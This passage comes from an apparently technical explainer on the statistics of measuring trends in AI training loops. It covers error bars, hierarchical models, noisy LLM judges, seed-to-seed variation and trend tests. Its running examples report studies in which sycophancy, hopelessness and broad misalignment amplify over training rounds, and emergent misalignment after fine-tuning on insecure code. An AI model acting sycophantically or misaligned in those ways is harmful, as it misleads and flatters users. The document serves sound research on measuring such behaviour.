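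The problem is worst when a score is near 0% or 100%. If none of 50 answers is sycophantic, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling 50 zeros can only produce zeros. When a training loop starts from a model that doesn't show the behaviour, an error bar of zero at round 0 makes any later rise look more certain than it is.

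Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that are equally easy to compute. The Wilson interval finds every true rate p for which the observed score p̂ would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at p instead of at p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1−p) / n)

For 0 sycophantic answers in 50, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%. The Bayesian alternative starts with every true rate equally likely and updates on the data. After S sycophantic answers in n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 0 of 50, this interval also ends at about 7%.

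The choice of method can change the conclusion when comparing two rounds. Suppose a loop produces 0 sycophantic answers in 50 at round 0 and 4 in 50 at round 4, with fresh prompts each time. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.04. Under the two Beta distributions, the probability that the true rate fell is 2.8%, which is above 2.5%, so a 95% interval for the change just includes zero. Fisher's exact test, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too conservative for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.12. If both rounds use the same prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that also estimates the correlation between the two sets of answers.

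Their simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In further simulations with mostly high or mostly low true rates, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true rate at least as often as the normal intervals did.

The choice of interval doesn't matter much for the invented loop. For 80 sycophantic answers in 400, the normal interval runs from 16.1% to 23.9% and the Wilson interval from 16.4% to 24.2%. Wang considers the normal approximation adequate above about 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues want a few hundred. The disagreement has little practical importance because the Wilson interval takes no extra effort and works at any sample size.

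### Hierarchical models

Many evaluations have several complications at once. For example, a sycophancy test may cover eight topics with 20 prompts each, repeat some prompts more than others and score every round. A hierarchical model can account for all of this in one analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, especially for tests with fewer than 20 results per group. Tests this small are common for AI agents because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

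The simplest model in *HiBayES* has one level of grouping:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), logit(pⱼ) = dⱼ, dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Topic j has yⱼ sycophantic answers out of nⱼ, and logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)) converts a rate into log-odds, which can take any real value. The last part of the model uses data from each topic to help estimate the rates for the others. If seven topics have rates near 20% and the eighth has 10 sycophantic answers in 20, the model estimates the eighth topic's rate at somewhat below 50%, because part of its high score is probably luck. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The less data a topic has, the more its estimate moves towards the others.

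For a training loop, a natural extension is

logit(pᵢⱼ) = rⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ,

where rⱼ is the level of the behaviour in round j, uᵢ is prompt i's general tendency to invite flattery, and vᵢⱼ is the part of that tendency specific to round j. The uᵢ terms do the same work as pairing. Repeated answers make it possible to separate vᵢⱼ from prediction noise, and further terms can represent topics. The rounds should keep separate levels, because partial pooling would pull their scores together and shrink the change under study.

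*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST guidance, recommends statistical models of this type. In its analysis of 22 language models, the statistical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for accuracy on the wider population of questions. The added precision comes from extra assumptions about how questions vary, which the researcher has to check.

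The benefit of a hierarchical model depends on how much data there is. Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks. They argue that conventional error bars were misleadingly narrow, but they compared bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals. A conventional 95% interval for coding runs from about 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. The more useful difference was in the estimate of overall performance. Pooling all the tasks gives about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning tasks as coding tasks, whereas the hierarchical estimate is midway between the scores of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning.

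*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* provides stronger evidence for small samples. It compares four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. On the agent benchmark, it used both a hierarchical model and a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters to estimate how much extra reasoning helped. The hierarchical model's estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

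The drawback is that assumptions made in advance, called priors, carry more weight when data are scarce. The coding and reasoning example uses a prior under which domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. The observed gap was about 1.8, and with thousands of results, the prior had little effect on the estimate. With 20 prompts per topic, the same prior would pull the estimates for truly different topics close together. A researcher should therefore report the priors and repeat the analysis with wider ones.

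Even a careful model of the prompts does not capture all the noise. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent yes-or-no results would, especially for agents. Adding a parameter for this excess variation greatly improved the fit on a mathematics test and on a test of tool use.

### When a model is the judge

Researchers usually analyse a model judge's verdicts as if they were facts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes this as the status quo and as far too risky.

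An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair, and it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority outcome in 25% of cases. These figures probably overstate the problem for most evaluations. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order, so some reversals may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

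Other tests found more consistent judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, though that was comparable to the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) measured how well repeated judgements of AI agents' work agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was above 0.70 for nearly all its measures and reached 0.93 for efficiency.

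Consistent scores can still be inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay scoring, found that judges gave repeatable scores that were wrong in a direction particular to each judge. Repeated scoring by such a judge narrows the error bar around the wrong value. Reliability coefficients can also mislead. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge had a reliability of only 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have had the same reliability on the same answers.

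What matters for a trend is how often the judge is wrong in each direction. Let θ be the true rate of sycophancy. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the chance that it flags a sycophantic answer, and its specificity q₀ is the chance that it clears an honest one. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the rate that the judge reports is

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

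If the error rates stay the same in every round, the last term cancels when one round's score is subtracted from another's:

p₄ − p₀ = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)(θ₄ − θ₀).

The factor q₀ + q₁ − 1 is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge with constant error rates and a positive J therefore preserves the direction of a change but shrinks its size. It does not create a false trend, but it makes a real one harder to detect. Random and consistent errors shrink the difference in the same way, but repeated verdicts can reduce only the random ones.

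In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews made the same point. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its J was 0.84. To show the size of the effect, the table applies these rates, and those of two hypothetical judges, to the invented loop.

| Judge | Judged rate at round 0 (true rate 20%) | Judged rate at round 4 (true rate 28%) | Judged rise (true rise 8 points) | Power with fresh prompts |
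|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20.0% | 28.0% | 8.0 points | 76% |
| Error rates of GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 26.7% | 6.7 points | 61% |
| Wrong 13.6% of the time in both directions | 28.2% | 34.0% | 5.8 points | 43% |
| Sensitivity 20%, specificity 100% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 1.6 points | 19% |

With GPT-5.4's error rates, the score at round 0 is almost exactly right because missed cases and false alarms happen to cancel, but the measured rise across rounds is still too small. Checking that a judge reports the correct overall rate in one round therefore doesn't show that it measures the change between rounds correctly.

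A sensitivity of 20% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring a commercial AI agent recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure. When such a judge reports no failures, human labels are still needed to put an upper limit on the true failure rate.

If the researcher has human labels for some answers, the Rogan–Gladen estimator reverses the distortion:

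θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

Dividing by J restores the size of a difference but not the lost power, because it enlarges the noise along with the signal. The error rates are also estimates. GPT-5.4's sensitivity was estimated from 70 matching pairs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval from 77% to 93%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty.

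The correction can mislead if the researcher applies the same error rates to models whose answers the judge assesses with different accuracy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Labelling answers only from round 0 carries the same risk if training changes how the model writes.

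Labelling answers from every round avoids this assumption but adds noise. Suppose people label 200 answers from each of rounds 0 and 4, and the judge has GPT-5.4's error rates. The standard error of the corrected score at round 0 is about 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 for a perfect judge. If each round uses fresh prompts and its own correction, the standard error of the net change is about 4.5 points, and the 8-point rise has a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.008.

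## Repeating the whole loop

Even a perfect measurement of every round would describe only the models that one run produced. The claim that a loop raises sycophancy is about the training procedure, so the evidence for it depends on the number of runs. Extra prompts or rounds cannot make up for missing runs.

### The run as the unit of evidence

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. The researcher could weigh the brains of five males and five females once each, or the brains of one male and one female five times each. Both designs yield ten measurements, but the second compares only two animals, so its p-value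 is meaningless as a test of sex differences.

Statisticians have warned about pseudoreplication since at least 1929, but it remains common. Lazic and colleagues sampled 200 animal studies in which researchers treated a parent and measured its offspring. Only 22% counted the right units, 46% committed pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

The sample size is the number of units that independently receive the treatment. In a training loop, the treatment is the recipe and each run is a unit that receives it. Lazic and colleagues' conditions for a genuine repeat carry over easily to runs. Each run needs its own random draws and its own execution of every step, and it must not use text or weights from another run.

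*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the equivalent example for computing. A network simulation that records a million packets in one run has one experimental unit, observed a million times. Language-model researchers have begun to follow the same rule. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a training run from one seed as the unit. It counts saved checkpoints of that run, and any further training that starts from them, as repeated measurements of the run.

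### Why extra prompts do not help

Suppose the recipe in the invented loop has no effect on average, but the true net change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher runs the loop once, with 400 fresh prompts per round, and compares rounds 0 and 4 using the usual standard error of 2.8 points. About 18% of such runs will show a significant change at the 0.05 level. With 40,000 prompts per round, the standard error falls to 0.28 points and about 85% of runs will show one. Most of these changes are real differences between the first and last models of the run, but it is a mistake to attribute them to the recipe.

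Extra rounds have the same limitation. They give more detail about one run, but chance events early in that run affect every later round.

A sound analysis reduces each run to a single number, such as its net change or slope, and compares those numbers. Suppose three runs of the invented loop show net changes of 4, 8 and 12 points. The average is 8, with a standard deviation of 4 and a standard error of 4/√3, or 2.3 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the researcher uses the t distribution, which allows for that uncertainty. The p-value is 0.07 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. If the researcher instead pooled the answers as though one model had answered 1,200 prompts per round, the same average rise would have a p-value of about 0.000004.

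If all the runs answer the same prompts, an unlucky choice of prompts shifts every run's results in the same way, and the spread between runs does not reveal it. Using fresh prompts for each run avoids this, as does a hierarchical model with terms for both runs and prompts. The average can also hide differences between runs. If sycophancy rises by 40 points in half the runs and stays flat in the others, the average rise is 20 points, which no single run showed, so it's worth plotting every run.

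### What a new run has to change

A loop has at least four sources of randomness: the training of the starting model, the text that models write for later rounds, the order of the training examples, and the training seed, which sets things like the initial values of newly added weights. Changing a seed in a configuration file may not change all of them. For example, a researcher who reuses saved round-1 answers has repeated only the later part of the loop.

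In ordinary training, changing one source of randomness can vary the results nearly as much as changing several. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error) was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources acted separately, their variances would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.0105. More likely, any small disturbance sends training down a different path. Researchers can separate the sources by training with every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of data-order seeds, as *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did.

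Repeated runs that share a component, such as a pretrained model, are not independent samples of the variation that component introduces. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) used a public collection built from 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT, an early language model, each fine-tuned with five seeds. It kept one fine-tuning seed per copy, which left 25 of the 125 runs. Dropping the other 100 lost little, because the variance among the 25 was within 20% of the variance among all 125 on each of three tasks.

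Repeating a run with newly sampled data can leave most of the data unchanged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned one model per setting, then repeated one setting five times with newly sampled training documents. The pool of documents was only about 20% larger than each run needed, so any two runs shared 81% to 84% of their documents. The paper acknowledges that the spread between the five runs is therefore a lower bound on the spread that independent data would give.

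Whether to retrain the starting model for each run depends on the claim. If a company wants to know what a loop does to one released model, every run should start from that model. If the researchers made the starting model themselves and the claim covers the whole procedure, they have to retrain it for each run.

### Three seeds in Greek

Even a single round of fine-tuning can produce results that vary enough to hide the effects under study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed, and for several weeks they treated this as a problem with their training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times with different seeds, which changed only the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The benchmark was fixed and the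 models answered without random sampling, so any difference came from training.

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers missing the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average scores ranged over 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. That range was larger than every effect of data or recipe the project had measured, and the experiment overturned five conclusions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had written down. The benchmark's size implied a sampling error of about ±3.4 points, so the usual error bar would have missed the larger source of uncertainty, the variation between runs. Two runs scored almost the same and one scored much worse, which looks more like an occasional failure than symmetric noise.

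The language of reasoning did not vary between runs. The untrained models never reasoned in Greek on Greek questions, and all three fine-tuned models did. This measure was at its ceiling and had little room to vary, but the length of the reasoning, which had no ceiling, also stayed between 132 and 152 words. In contrast, the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. A researcher therefore can't assume that the run-to-run variation measured for one behaviour applies to another.

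Kirouane and Petrocheilos also worked out how many runs a reliable comparison of two recipes would need. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and each recipe gets n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). To detect a true difference Δ with 90% power at the 0.05 level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 1.28 of these standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)².

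With σ = 4.4, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points, but they did not have the budget for either.

Even these numbers are rough, because three runs give only an imprecise estimate of σ. The 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and with those limits the formula gives anything from 3 to about 400 seeds for the 6.3-point difference. Three runs were enough to show that single-run differences were unreliable, but too few to plan the next experiment precisely.

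One accuracy effect survived because the project had by then trained many models. Six were trained only on examples with written-out reasoning, and nine were then also trained on ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos treated each trained model as one observation and compared this gap with the gaps from other ways of dividing the 15 models into groups of six and nine, which gave a p-value of 0.0008. But these were historical runs, and the version of the training data varied within both groups. Only 16 divisions respected the data version, and the actual division ranked second among them by size of gap, for a p-value of 0.125. Treating each model as one observation was correct, but it did not make up for the unbalanced design.

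### How often amplification recurs

Roe and colleagues ran the most extensive repeats of a training loop, covering seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They trained models on chat answers, free-form documents and preference pairs, but did not use all three methods for every trait. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts per trait from 1 to 100.

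Their seeded model, the one first trained to show the trait, serves here as round 0. A run counted as amplification if

max over j ≥ 4 of [s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15,

where s is the trait score and Mⱼ is the model after round j. The threshold was meant to exceed the noise in their scoring. The rule is looser than a test of net change, since a run that peaks in round 4 and then falls back still counts, and taking the highest of several rounds gives noise more than one chance to reach 15 points.

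Amplification was rare when the weights were reset each round (12 of 270 trials with documents, for instance), and small changes in the settings could remove it. Superstitious optimism grew when the seeded model had learned from 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 generated answers. With 26 examples, it faded almost to nothing by round 6. High scores could also be misleading, since in one amplified run the model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism while producing mostly repeated emojis.

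Roe and colleagues then repeated cases of amplification from the chat setting ten times each, with new seeds and the same settings. When they kept the original seeded model, a case of superstitious optimism recurred in 0 of 10 runs, a case of sycophancy in 5 of 10 and a case of hopelessness in 8 of 10. When they also retrained the seeded model, none of these cases recurred. The table covers all their repeats, including further settings for the same traits.

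| Trait | Amplified, same seeded model | Amplified, seeded model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss (decaying learning rate) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Bliss (constant learning rate) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness (weights carried over) | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
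| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The overall rate of 25% with the same seeded model depends heavily on one trait, hopelessness. Without that trait, the rate is 7 of 110, or 6%. The 170 runs are also less informative than 170 independent runs would be, because they are 17 groups of ten and the runs within each group share a seeded model.

Roe and colleagues had searched for the smallest number of examples that would bring the seeded model to a given trait score, and for hopelessness the score rose very steeply. Going from 14 to 16 examples took the score from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold, and two more took it past 80%. A model retrained on the same few examples with a new seed often failed to acquire the trait, so the loop had nothing to amplify, which explains the second column. Once a suitable hopeless model existed, the loop usually made it more hopeless (first column), but the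 full procedure, starting from an ordinary model, hardly ever did (second column).

All of these cases entered the experiment because they had already amplified once. Their first runs are therefore a biased sample, so Roe and colleagues were right to count only the new runs. For the same reason, a researcher who notices a trend in one run and repeats the loop to check it should count only the repeats.

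Continual preference training gave very different results. Superstitious optimism rose in every run with at least 80 preference pairs per round, across a range of values for the penalty that limits how far each round moves the model. Bliss also rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The rise persisted when the rejected answers came from a recent model instead of the initial one.

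These runs varied the settings, and Roe and colleagues did not report repeating any setting with new seeds. Still, neighbouring settings mostly gave similar results. The results should have been more scattered if seeds mattered as much here as in the chat experiments. The agreement also suggests that the rise doesn't depend on one exact combination of settings. But it gives no clean estimate of run-to-run variation, because differences between the runs mix the effects of settings and seeds.

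### Two seeds and a changed verdict

Many studies stop at two seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used two to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. A language model rated 720 answers from each fine-tuned model for alignment on a scale of 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored for six of the models.

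| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
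| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

A researcher who used only seed 200 would have reported emergent misalignment in five models, and one who used only seed 100 would have reported it in two. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the results from seed 200 alone would have suggested that insecure code made the model significantly better aligned.

Evaluation noise alone can move a p-value across 0.05, so a change of verdict does not prove that the two runs differed. Calculated from the p-values, the two results for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base are only about 0.7 standard errors apart. Those for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are about 2.8 standard errors apart, which is harder to attribute to evaluation noise, although at least one of 11 models would show a gap that large by chance about 5% of the time.

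Two runs are also far too few to estimate how much a single model's results vary from run to run. A 95% interval based on the t distribution extends 12.7 standard errors to each side of the average of two runs. Even for Qwen3-235B, whose two results nearly agree, the interval would barely include zero.

One way round this is to pool the variation across models. Eleven of the models had results for both seeds, and the gaps between their seeds imply a standard deviation of about 0.53 points per run, including evaluation noise. If that figure applied to every model, the interval for an average of two runs would extend about 0.83 points to each side. Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would then show a rise, as the two consistent models do, and GPT-OSS-20B would show a fall. But the gaps ranged from 0.04 to 1.36 points, so one figure probably doesn't fit all the models.

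### When the loop is too expensive to repeat

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends at least ten seeds as a practical minimum. The main objection to requiring repeats is that nobody can retrain a frontier model ten times to put an error bar on a trend. The objection is weaker for most published loops, which fine-tune small or medium-sized models. Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 models. In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos learned more from the seed experiment, which took one additional training run, than from five new versions of their data.

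If a loop is too expensive to repeat, a researcher can partly compensate by repeating it several times on a smaller model and using the run-to-run variation there to estimate the large model's. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* has a similar design, with three to five seeds per size for many of its small models and single runs for some of the larger ones. This estimate is reliable only if variation is similar at both scales. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with at least 235 billion parameters, so repeats on a small model could have missed the effect.

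Another option is to branch late, for example by saving the model after round 3 and repeating only the last round with new seeds. This measures only the variation that arises after the branch. Suppose each of the four rounds in the invented loop adds an independent chance change with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and every change persists. Complete runs then have a standard deviation of 3 points (1.5 × √4), but branches from round 3 have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, which is a quarter of the variance. The repeats by Roe and colleagues show how misleading a shared starting point can be, since hopelessness amplified in 36 of 60 runs that shared a seeded model with the original and in none of the 60 that did not.

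The substitute that takes the least compute needs no new training. When varying the seed would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in scores among the last few checkpoints of a single run. This can reveal a score that jumps around between checkpoints, but not whether the whole run would have turned out differently with another seed, as happened with seed 43 in the Greek study.

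Very large effects are easier to defend with few runs. If similar loops vary by about 5 points between runs, a 60-point rise in one run is hard to attribute to the choice of seed. But one run gives no information about this variation, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere, and the Greek study shows how uncertain an estimate from three runs can be.

The remaining option is to limit the claim to the run that took place, so that its error bar needs to cover only evaluation noise. This is the relevant claim for a company deciding whether to release the resulting model, because users will get this model and not an average across seeds. OpenAI could tell that it should withdraw its April 2025 update without repeating the training, but it would need repeats to say whether the same recipe would make the next model sycophantic too.

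## Trend tests for a handful of rounds

A trend test combines all the scores into one statistic that grows when later scores tend to be higher, so it suits a claim of an ordered trend. Comparing only the first and last scores ignores those in between, and testing every step separately takes far more data than most loops produce. The choice of trend test depends mainly on which scores came from the same run.

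| Test | Data it takes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mann-Kendall | One score per round from one run | The loop ran once, with at least four scores |
| Page's L | Several runs, each scored at every round | The question is whether any of these runs has a trend |
| Slope per run, then a t-test | Several runs, each scored at every round | The claim is about the recipe |
| Jonckheere-Terpstra | Different runs at each round | Each run stopped at one round and has one score |
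| Cochran-Armitage | Counts of yes-or-no answers in each round | The claim is about one run, with fresh prompts each round |

### One series of scores: Mann-Kendall

The Mann-Kendall test counts the pairs of rounds in which the later score is higher and subtracts the pairs in which it is lower:

S = Σ_{i<j} sign(yⱼ − yᵢ),

where yⱼ is the measured score after round j. A tied pair adds nothing. For the scores 20, 22, 21, 26 and 28, nine pairs rise and one falls, so S is 8.

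The test assumes that, without a trend, every ordering of the scores is equally likely (the exchangeable null). This is true if the level never changes and every score has independent noise of the same size. Using the same prompts in every round doesn't violate this assumption, since an unusually tempting set of prompts raises all the scores alike. Carry-over does violate it, as the next section explains.

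Under this null, exact p-values come from counting orderings. Only one of the n! ways to order n scores is a perfect rise, so a perfect rise has a one-sided p-value of 1/n!. There are n − 1 orderings with a single falling pair, each made by swapping two neighbours in the perfect order. Adding the perfect order itself gives a single falling pair a p-value of n/n!.

| Scores in the series | Possible orderings | p-value, perfect order | p-value, one adjacent swap |
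|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 4/24 = 0.167 |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 = 0.0083 | 5/120 = 0.042 |
| 6 | 720 | 1/720 = 0.0014 | 6/720 = 0.0083 |

Since n/n! equals 1/(n−1)!, one small dip weakens the evidence as much as losing a round would. In *Revisiting the Kendall Tau Statistic and Kendall's Tau Table Giving P-values*, Chastek and Rahman (2005) extend the count to every value of S by repeatedly inserting a new highest score into each shorter ordering. For five scores, 1 ordering has no falling pairs, 4 have one and 9 have two, so the p-value for two falling pairs is (1 + 4 + 9)/120 = 14/120, or 0.117.

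Three scores from one run cannot reach the 5% level, however large the rise. Four scores reach it only if each is higher than the last, and five can still reach it with one adjacent pair swapped. A two-sided test doubles these p-values, so four scores in perfect order no longer reach the 5% level.

The limit arises because the test uses only the ranks of the scores, so 5%, 50% and 95% get the same p-value, 1/6, as 20.0%, 20.1% and 20.2%. With 400 prompts per round, the changes in the first series are far larger than the evaluation noise, and an ordinary comparison of round 0 with round 2 would establish a net change in that run.

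Software might not use the exact count. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US government laboratory, compares a standardised S with the normal distribution. The simplest way to standardise S is to divide it by √(n(n−1)(2n+5)/18). For five scores with one swap, this gives a p-value of 0.025, while the exact value is 0.042. Chastek and Rahman recommend this approximation only for series of more than 25 scores.

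*Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty* (2021) addresses the fact that the ordinary test ignores the size of differences. The ordinary test sometimes missed clearly visible trends in data about blood donors. The extension counts a pair of values as rising or falling only if the difference between them is large enough to be meaningful.

Ignoring small differences makes a trend much harder to detect in a short series. Suppose the scores are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, in that order, and the researcher ignores differences below 3 points. The four pairs of neighbouring rounds drop out, and the other six pairs all rise. Of the 120 possible orderings of these scores, 8 put those six pairs in rising order, so the p-value is 8/120, or 0.067. With all ten pairs counted, it would be 0.0083.

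### Several runs: Page's L

Repeating the loop makes short series usable. Under the null, the probability that three independent runs of three scores each are all in perfect order is (1/6)³ = 1/216, or about 0.005. Even with two such runs, it is 1/36, or about 0.028.

Page's test extends this calculation to imperfect orders. It takes a table with m runs as rows and n rounds as columns. SciPy's *page_trend_test*, the documentation for a widely used Python function, gives the steps from Page's original paper of 1963:

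1. Fix the predicted order before looking at the scores. For a training loop this means choosing between a rise and a fall.
2. Rank the scores within each run, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest.
3. Add up the ranks in each column to get R₁, …, Rₙ.
4. Multiply each column's total by its predicted rank and add the products: L = 1×R₁ + 2×R₂ + … + n×Rₙ.

The exact p-value is the share of all (n!)^m combinations of orderings that give an L at least as large as the observed one. Scores are ranked within each run, so differences in overall level between runs don't affect the test. For example, one seed could produce scores near 10% and another near 40%. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, states the null as no difference between columns "apart from an effect of blocks", and here each run is a block.

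The runs have to be independent, and a shared starting model can undermine this. If the researcher scores that model once and enters the same round-0 score in every row, a score that is low by chance makes every run appear to rise. If noise is the only source of variation, the chance that three runs of three scores are all in perfect order is then 1/56 instead of 1/216. Scoring round 0 separately for each run, with fresh prompts, avoids the problem.

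For large tables, software approximates L by a normal distribution with mean mn(n+1)²/4 and variance mn²(n+1)(n²−1)/144. *A simple implementation of Page's L test* (Grossmann, 2023) simulated 10,000 tables without a trend, each with 100 subjects and five conditions, and found that the approximation produced about the right number of false positives. But training loops rarely have more than a few runs, and SciPy's documentation warns that the approximation is inaccurate for tables with up to 12 rows and 8 columns. In its example, where ten students rated three teaching methods, the exact p-value was 0.0018 and the approximate one was 0.0013.

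A significant L does not imply a steady rise. In *The Page test is not a trend test* (Stadler, 2017), simulated series of ten scores had only one real change, after the first score, which was always the lowest. The other nine were in random order. With four series per dataset, the test was significant at the 5% level about half the time, and with ten series, 88% of the time.

A jump followed by a plateau still counts as an ordered trend, because later levels are never below earlier ones. Stadler also simulated a harder case for the test, in which the score jumped after the third round and then fell at each of the remaining six steps. Page's test showed a significant rise in 99% of these datasets, although rising and falling pairs were equally common on average. L gives more weight to differences between distant rounds, so the early jump outweighed the decline. Stadler suggests computing the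 Mann-Kendall S for each series and combining the results, which gives every pair the same weight.

### One slope per run

The previous section reduced each run to a single number before comparing runs. Medical statisticians call this the summary-measures method and use it when each patient has several measurements. For a trend, the natural summary is the slope of the straight line that best fits the run's scores. With scores from rounds 0 to 4, the slope is

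b = (−2y₀ − y₁ + y₃ + 2y₄) / 10.

The middle score has no weight because it lies at the centre of the line. The researcher then tests whether the average slope over the m runs, b̄, differs from zero:

t = b̄ / (s/√m),

where s is the standard deviation of the slopes. The result follows a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom if the runs are independent and the slopes are roughly normal. Nothing needs to be independent within a run. If an accident in round 1 raises all the later scores, it changes that run's slope, and the variation between slopes includes its effect.

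The summary should match the claim. A claim about net change should use y₄ − y₀, while a claim about speed could use the number of rounds until sycophancy reaches a fixed level. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/Auc*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit, recommends the time to reach a particular value for questions about delay.

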